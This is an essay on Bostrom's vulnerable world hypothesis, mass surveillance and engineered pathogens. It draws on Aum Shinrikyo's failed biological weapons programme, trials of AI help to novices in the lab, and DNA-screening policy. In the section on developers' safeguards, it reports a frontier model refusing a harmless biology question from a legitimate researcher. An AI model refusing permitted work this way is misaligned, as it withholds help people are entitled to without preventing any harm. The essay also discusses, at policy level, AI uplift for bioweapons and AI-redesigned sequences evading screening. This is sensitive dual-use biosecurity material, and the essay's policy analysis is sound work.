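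Bostrom uses two cases to show how a technology's ease of use trades off against its destructiveness. In both, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a pathogen that can kill billions after being released in a single place. Civilization would then probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take 1,200 bombs to kill 1.2 billion, which a single pathogen could do.

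"Easy nukes" crosses the threshold by the other route, through many separate attacks. One person could hardly build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But if anyone could make a bomb, Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each destroy a city, for reasons such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. They would not have to cooperate or even know of each other.

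### Why he settles on policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks the first two can offer only partial protection.

Halting technology altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in its own right. He does favour holding back particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let states make weapons material in smaller plants with less energy. He would also speed up protective work, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. He calls this differential technological development. It gains time, but that is not enough if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

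Changing motives fails because even a large change would reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce it by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker, dozens or thousands to devastate civilization. Suppose the residual contains 8,000 people, and the number needed is equally likely to fall within each doubling from one to 8,000 (one to two, two to four, and so on). Halving the residual to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed is above 4,000. There are about 13 doublings between one and 8,000, so the chance of that is about one in 13, or 8 percent.

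More specific measures also have limits. Secrecy fails once others can rediscover the dangerous idea, guarding materials fails if they are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks many vulnerabilities would require both, because a pandemic that began in one country that failed to control its population could kill billions everywhere. He compares a state that refused to do such policing, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Global governance would also address dangers that domestic policing does little about, such as a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. A single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would provide enough global governance for this argument,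 even without a democratic world government.

Bostrom wants a general solution, one that would work whatever the next black ball turned out to be. Safeguards on plutonium protect only against bombs that need plutonium. But generality also makes his proposal very burdensome, since a system meant to catch any conceivable attack has to watch everyone, even in years when no such weapon exists. Bostrom says that a prudent effort might begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key equipment.

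He also gives less attention to limiting the damage from attacks. He accepts that a vulnerability ends once affordable technology can keep the harm tolerable, and he recommends work on air filters and public health. But he doesn't list resilience among his ways to stabilize the world.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing could look like. (The original panopticon was a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.) Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

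If something looks suspicious, the tag sends its recording to a human "freedom officer". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and AI programs monitor the officers. Bostrom also suggests sending anonymized recordings to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing them to the authorities only if at least ten think the matter deserves investigation. He chose the Orwellian names on purpose, as a reminder of how else a government could use such a system.

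Bostrom says that if the yearly cost fell to around $140 per person, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion. He thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The $140 is hypothetical, though, and he gives no breakdown of it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically cut the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires, which makes a low figure more believable but doesn't confirm $140. The figure also leaves out lost privacy and a harm Bostrom himself raises, that of people becoming dull and guarded because they think everything they do is on the record.

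The sum also depends on how much work the AI leaves for people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to check 8 million false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would take 250,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. A rich world could pay them, but they would also be looking into innocent people's lives nearly 3 billion times a year.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

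Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He also said that people might use AI for totalitarian rule, as well as for weapons of mass destruction.

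Bostrom doesn't claim that surveillance is justified all things considered. His paper says almost nothing about its drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he considers them weak. A commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom on this point, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball appears, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious release.

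Bostrom's claim is conditional, but his argument about timing makes it less modest than it sounds. He says a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas the warning might come only hours or days ahead. For example, somebody might read a newly published biology paper and post a simple way to turn its result into a weapon. A society that waited for proof of the danger would be too late. So Bostrom raises the possibility of building the system beforehand and leaving most of its powers unused.

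Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government would only have to switch the system on. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. That may be so, but a government could use the same reasoning to justify building the system in any decade, since an undiscovered black ball is always possible.

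### How many attackers would get through

An example shows how accurate such a system would have to be. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is a would-be attacker, which makes 8,000. Bostrom considers it plausible that the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy a city, is a larger share than that. Suppose also that the system catches 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Both percentages are illustrative.

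| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers (8,000) | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else (about 8 billion) | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

Although the monitor classifies 99.9 percent of the population correctly, only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is an attacker. Innocent people outnumber attackers so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

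Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. This monitor would flag a thousand innocent people for every plotter. To lower that to a hundred, it would have to flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

Officers could review every alarm before anyone is imprisoned. Suppose they correctly clear 99 percent of the innocent people but mistakenly clear 1 percent of the attackers. The number of innocent suspects falls from 8 million to 80,000, but the number of attackers at large rises from 80 to 159. In practice the review would probably help less, because behaviour that confuses the software may confuse the officers too, especially if preparing an attack looks like ordinary work. If the weapon needs only glass, metal and a battery, a person repairing a lamp could look much like a person building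 a bomb.

Whether 80 missed attackers are too many depends on how much damage each can do and how quickly the attacks come. If each destroys a city and kills a million people, 80 million die, about 1 percent of the world's population. That is a death toll on the scale of the Second World War, but one fifteenth of Bostrom's threshold for deaths. Without the monitor there would be 8,000 attackers, more than enough to destroy every large city on Earth. If the 80 attacks were spread over 40 years, at two a year, people could rebuild, spread out and improve the monitor between attacks. If all 80 hit the richest cities in one week, the economic collapse alone might amount to devastation.

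If any one attacker can end civilization, the same monitor will almost certainly fail, because its chance of catching all 8,000 is 0.99 to the power of 8,000, which is practically zero. For an even chance of catching them all, it would have to catch each attacker with a probability of about 99.991 percent. For a 99 percent chance, it could miss only about one attacker in 800,000. Bostrom accepts that the worst cases require "virtually perfect reliability". Schneier's point that no security is perfect is therefore a stronger objection to the proposal in the cases that seem to justify it than in milder ones.

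How well monitoring would work also depends heavily on how many attackers there are. Many of the motives that Bostrom lists for destroying a city are poor reasons for destroying the world. An extortionist wants to live to collect the money, and somebody seeking revenge usually has particular enemies in mind. The forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only ten people alive did, a system that caught each attacker with 99 percent probability would have a 90 percent chance of catching them all. But the risk would grow as new attackers appeared, and by the seventieth there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one had got through.

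Monitoring looks even more effective with Sotos's figures. His 39-year case implies about one attempt every 56 years, and stopping 99 percent of them would extend median survival to about 3,900 years. So a fallible monitor could add thousands of years if attempts were that rare, but almost no time if thousands of people were determined to act. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because individuals have never had access to such a weapon.

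### Doubts about the danger

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but raised two objections in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, germs, aircraft and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had not seen anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of these harms.

Hanson quotes two people who had looked for a trend in how much damage individuals can do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage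 that small actors do.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that individual destructive power has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who makes no claim about past trends and worries about a single discovery. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of the power of explosives up to 1938. Nielsen notes that even in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

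Still, the lack of a trend should affect how likely we think the hypothesis is. None of the many inventions of the past two centuries has yet given a lone individual the power to destroy a city. This record may be a poor guide to the future if AI changes who can use advanced science. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that it would confer power and lower the barriers to dangerous technologies. He considers this more basic than whether such an AI would escape human control, though his argument is also a prediction.

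### Doubts about the cure

Hanson also objects that Bostrom leaves out the drawbacks of stronger governance on the grounds that everyone knows them. He argues that if researchers look for new reasons to want more governance, they should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. He cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios will lead to bad policy in the same way. Extreme scenarios exist on both sides, and they may be very hard to weigh against each other.

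Bostrom himself describes an extreme scenario that counts against his proposal, in which a sufficiently harmful ideology captures a world government. Political progress might then end for good, because no independent country would remain to show that people could live differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that surveillance could identify bioterrorists or coup plotters, but could also help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time.

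Suppose, for illustration, that the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that universal surveillance would prevent half of the resulting catastrophes. Surveillance would then lower the chance of devastation by ten percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by ten points, and the two outcomes were equally bad, the net benefit would be zero, even before counting the money and the lost privacy. Bostrom says, correctly, that the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he does not estimate how large the downsides are, so a government cannot decide from his argument whether to build the system.

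The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in press at the journal that published Bostrom's paper. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would like to destroy civilization. If so, creeping surveillance could also enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people instead.

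A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for more research. In the example above, if the monitor caught 99 percent of would-be attackers, their number would have to grow a hundredfold, from 8,000 to 800,000, before as many got through as would have without it. If the monitor caught only half, their number would only have to double. The objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is oppressive but misses many attackers, which might be true of many real systems.

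### Looking into the urn

Ćirković's main complaint is that Bostrom's urn treats invention as something close to a random draw, when new technologies grow out of existing ones through development and testing. Ćirković would like researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in strategy games that shows which inventions lead to which others. Society could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. Bostrom thinks it hopeless to give up technology in general, but Ćirković compares this to despairing of a broken-down car because it has thousands of parts. A good mechanic knows how the main groups of parts work together and which of them tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail.

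Bostrom anticipates some of this. He says the urn would be more realistic if the balls had textures that hinted at their colour, or if elastic bands tied some of them together, and his differential technological development only makes sense if people can partly foresee what a line of research will lead to. He and Ćirković differ over how much people can foresee. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say a useful map is impossible, but he concedes that researchers are far from having a comprehensive one. Mechanics also learn from cars that have already broken down, but nobody could learn about a civilization-ending technology that way.

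Nielsen imagines a planet to show how a danger might go unrecognized. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, so ordinary fires go out, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide. With a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, somebody could set the sand alight, and the fire might spread across the planet. The inhabitants, who had hardly ever seen a fire, would find the idea absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be possible in principle.

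He also points out that deliberate search can make things worse. Random processes in nature have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, so the world's survival over billions of years doesn't show that there is no easy way to destroy it. Someone who understands the science knows where to look. Because invention is not a random draw, people who want a black ball have an advantage too, as do those trying to avoid one.

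A published map of dangerous technologies would be an extreme case of this problem, because it would show attackers what to work on. The mapmakers could keep the worst parts secret, but like Szilard, they would then have to ask scientists to stay away from a subject without telling them why. A map could still help in deciding which work to fund or delay, particularly where the danger is already fairly obvious.

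### Nielsen's friendly world and beneficial surveillance

People who reject Bostrom's hypothesis usually hold a rival view without stating it, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with policing and global governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen sees a range of positions between this view and Bostrom's, so one is not simply the denial of the other. If the Friendly World Hypothesis is true, society can pursue science aggressively and ban specific harmful products, such as leaded gasoline, as they turn up. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, but he now doubts that open and aggressive exploration of basic science can remain the right policy forever.

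No experiment could settle whether the friendly view is true. Someone might try to refute it by inventing a cheap way to destroy the world, but success would not show that the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people mostly judge the question by intuitions from their own field, and that physicists and chemists are more willing than economists to believe in hidden dangers because they have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects. He finds that many others would rather not think about the question, and so accept the friendly view by default.

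He is extremely reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom proposes and suspects there are alternatives, but he doesn't think people should dismiss the idea reflexively. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet technology companies seem to have done individuals much less harm. He would like to know why, and whether deliberate design could do better. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

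Nielsen offers no design, but he finds it encouraging that people have hardly tried to make one. Most existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight, and few of them divide the work among organizations with different motives. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate and each sees only the information it legitimately needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes having AI systems do the monitoring and wiping their memories afterwards. Unlike a human guard, who cannot forget someone's private letters on command, a computer program can pass on a warning about a weapon and delete everything else it read.

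These ideas could make surveillance much less intrusive, but someone would still have to decide what the monitor looks for, and could later add political dissent to the list. Wiping the monitor's memory would not prevent this, because the monitor would still report whatever was on the new list. Requiring several parties to agree to any change might help, as long as they stayed independent of each other and of the government. Privacy guarantees also don't improve detection. A monitor that was never misused could still miss 80 out of 8,000 attackers, or flag 8 million innocent people to catch the rest.

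## Engineered pathogens: from Aum Shinrikyo to AI assistance

Nothing in history matches Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five people spend a year making a pathogen that kills billions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government, but the programme apparently killed nobody. Aum had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted to bring on the apocalypse, so its failure is useful evidence of what else a biological attack requires and which obstacles AI might reduce.

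### A rich group that failed

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he decided to hasten it after the group won only a token number of votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections.

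*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gave the first detailed account of the group's biological weapons programme. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had focused more on Aum's chemical weapons, which had killed people. The account relies on memories nearly twenty years old, and many details remain unclear.

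Danzig and his colleagues estimate that Aum produced about 450 tonnes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, and neither did a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1990 the group sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. The authorities didn't notice, and nobody seems to have fallen ill.

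In 1993 Aum attempted an anthrax attack by releasing bacteria from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police collected samples but did not test them for two years. The bacteria turned out to be a vaccine strain. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, so even a competent attack would have stayed local.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. This fell far short of the group's hope of setting off the end of the world.

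### Which barriers held

The first barrier was practical skill. Biologists call much of it tacit knowledge, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." By contrast, he thought a properly trained person could make chemical weapons by following the recipe. Aum's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria.

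The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. If the FBI was right to blame Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who had both the skill and the material, then one insider did more harm with anthrax than Aum Shinrikyo could, despite its wealth.

Aum was also badly run. Senior leaders drove the trucks themselves. They often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, so he was less likely to hear bad news. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes similar failures in the group's other programmes to unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Several members, for example, visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines.

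Aum's secrecy may have done the most damage to its weapons program. Bleek thinks the group avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase, and he considers the lack of a potent strain the likeliest reason for both biological failures. If he is right, ordinary sales records worked as a control point without anyone at the collections having to recognize a terrorist. Fear of the police also set Aum back. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police were not looking for weapons. Danzig and his colleagues call the pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", and Lawfare notes that Japan had no law specifically against making poison gas.

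Bleek describes the failure as overdetermined, meaning that if Aum had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. But Aum created some of these obstacles itself, and it kept returning to biology despite its failures. A more sensible group with the same persistence might get further.

### Expert advice without an expert

A chatbot might lower two of these barriers together. It could supply some of the expertise that Aum lacked, and a plotter could consult it without recruiting or confiding in anyone, although the company that runs it may be monitoring its use. This kind of help is called uplift, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it.

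Written tests, which involve no laboratory work, suggest that the uplift could be large. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while the latest AI models scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But novices who took the test with help from AI scored only 28 percent, about half of what the models achieved alone. Users who can't ask the right question or recognize a wrong answer evidently miss much of what a model can provide.

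*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

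Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is one person, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped or hindered people in finishing the sequence.

The trial also can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

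The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. In growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

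Even a gain of 1.4 would matter if it applied to every obstacle an attacker faced. If each of five steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, an attacker would be more than five times as likely to complete all five. The trial gives no sign that gains multiply in this way, since the estimated gain from the same model was only about 1.3 for the whole core sequence, again with a wide interval.

### What the trial leaves open

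The trial was in some ways easier than what a criminal would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could work only during the sessions, had eight weeks, and had received four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

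The main reason for caution is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones seem to give better advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND analyzed the participants' conversations. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of problem.

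If the novices in the trial failed partly because they followed bad instructions, better models might have helped them, but not much if they failed because they lacked manual skill. We can still only guess which mattered more, because no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Experts disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge provides. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Hindustan Times, which quotes him, adds that a textbook alone can't teach the essential skill of working out why a delicate experiment failed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) counters that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The two views are compatible, since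 Imperiale is talking about difficult work and the paper is about the easiest. In the trial, more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be one of the hard tasks, but very few finished the sequence.

AI could also replace some of the manual work. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. If such services spread, a customer's lack of manual skill will matter less, but the operators could check what customers order.

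Recent research suggests that AI could also extend what experts can do, which is a different concern from increasing the number of people who can do it. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments. Experienced scientists made and tested them, so the work provides little evidence about what novices could do.

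### What the developers say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. This does not mean the tests found that the models could provide such help, but a company may reasonably act before it has proof if the possible harm is great enough.

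Outside experts have sometimes been more alarmed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it had answered questions that he "hadn't thought to ask it". He considered the safeguards the company added afterwards insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers experts had complained about reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The trial partly supports the companies' reply for models of that period, but the fact that the information is public doesn't settle the matter, because a person may gain a lot from having scattered information selected, explained and put in order.

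Safeguards have become stricter as models have improved. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a harmless biology session that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in September 2026. A notice on the screen said that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The researcher had asked about a technique for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Several models that anyone can download answered the question, and an expert graded two of the answers at 85 percent. So the refusal inconvenienced a legitimate scientist without keeping the information from anybody. One example can't show how often this happens, but the restriction will do less good wherever downloadable models can answer the same question.

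### Why a pathogen favours the attacker

Amodei points out that a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. If the number of people infected doubles every five days, one infection becomes about a million in 100 days. Governments hope to produce vaccines for new diseases within 100 days, which would be extremely fast by past standards, but infections would keep doubling until people had received the doses.

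Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of SecureBio, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. He concludes that even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come much too late for a deliberate attack with a pathogen that spread as fast.

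Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access to the information needed to cause new pandemics single-handedly. Like Sotos's count of 180,000 authors, this figure estimates how many people could do it, not how many would try. The prediction depends on scientists identifying pathogens that could cause a pandemic and publishing their findings. To prevent this, Esvelt proposes a treaty against research meant to identify such pathogens, modeled on the nuclear test ban treaties.

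The treaty belongs to the first part of his strategy, which is to delay misuse. The second part is to detect outbreaks early, and the third is to defend people well enough to prevent nearly all infections. Delay can't last forever if knowledge keeps spreading, so its value depends on the detection systems and defenses society builds in the meantime.

### Screening DNA orders

The most practical way to delay misuse is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Scientists routinely send a genetic sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. The company can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it, and fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowing about a pathogen and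 having one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined many biosecurity experts in an open letter asking the United States to require such screening.

An attacker may need a supplier for synthetic DNA, as for plutonium, but synthetic DNA is cheap, common and nearly always harmless. A safeguards inspector can measure how much plutonium is in a container, but a DNA company has to judge what a sequence would do, so it must update its database as biology advances. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some sequences redesigned by AI could get past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned versions would be dangerous, and the software companies issued fixes before the study came out.

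That good outcome depended on friendly researchers finding the problem first. The episode also shows why regulators want screening to consider what a sequence does as well as whether it looks like something on a list. An American standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had still not published its promised guidance on how to comply, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

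On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, and NIST will test the suppliers itself.

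The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages through October 2027.

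The biggest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. An attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Many suppliers may screen every customer because that is simpler than running two systems, but firms that skip the checks can charge less. Major American suppliers support bills before Congress that would cover the whole market.

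*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the rules apply to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require them to. Gronvall adds that people can alter organisms in many ways without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but worries that NIST has much to do in little time without guaranteed funding.

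Europe has taken similar steps. The British government published guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but does not require them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers. This should work best on large exporters. A supplier that sells mostly at home has less reason to change, and China alone has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk.

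### How much screening is enough

Imperfect screening can still be useful. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work and helped pay for the novice trial, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and 90 percent of those caught a particular order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 72 percent chance of being caught.

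A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would face hardly any obstacle. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants governments and companies to disclose so little that an outsider can't tell which suppliers are lax. That is sensible, but it makes public accountability harder, since voters and journalists would like to know this too.

Aum seems to have avoided legitimate suppliers merely because they kept records, which suggests that the risk of getting caught may matter as much as the chance of being refused. Under the new American policy, screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a failed purchase could expose the plot. This will deter people who expect to need time and secrecy after placing the order, as most people trying to make a biological weapon do.

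Esvelt has estimated that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Nobody has tested this estimate, and it depends heavily on screening being universal. If it is correct, screening would lengthen the median survival time in Sotos's model as much as a monitor that stopped 99 percent of attempts, but screening that merely sent attackers to another supplier would hardly lengthen it.

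### Detecting an outbreak and stopping it

Attackers have the advantage in biology partly because society depends on remedies that each target one disease. Some defences work against almost any pathogen, including new ones, and governments could put them in place before an attack.

Early detection is one of them. Hospitals usually test for diseases they already suspect, but Esvelt would have laboratories routinely read all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. Any spreading pathogen would produce this sign, even an unknown one. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of a million means noticing it ten doublings, or about 50 days, earlier. SecureBio lists later studies of how well this works with wastewater and indoor air. Detecting an outbreak early is difficult because,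 when few people are infected, almost none of the genetic material in a sample comes from the new pathogen.

Detection matters most for what Esvelt calls a "stealth" pandemic, which infects many people before they become ill. In a "wildfire" pandemic, people fall ill so quickly that everyone knows about it. The danger is that the workers who supply food, water and electricity will stay home to protect themselves. Society could then break down even if most people might have survived the disease. Esvelt proposes stockpiling protective equipment good enough that essential workers would trust it with their lives. A reusable respirator can last for years in storage and doesn't need redesigning for each new virus.

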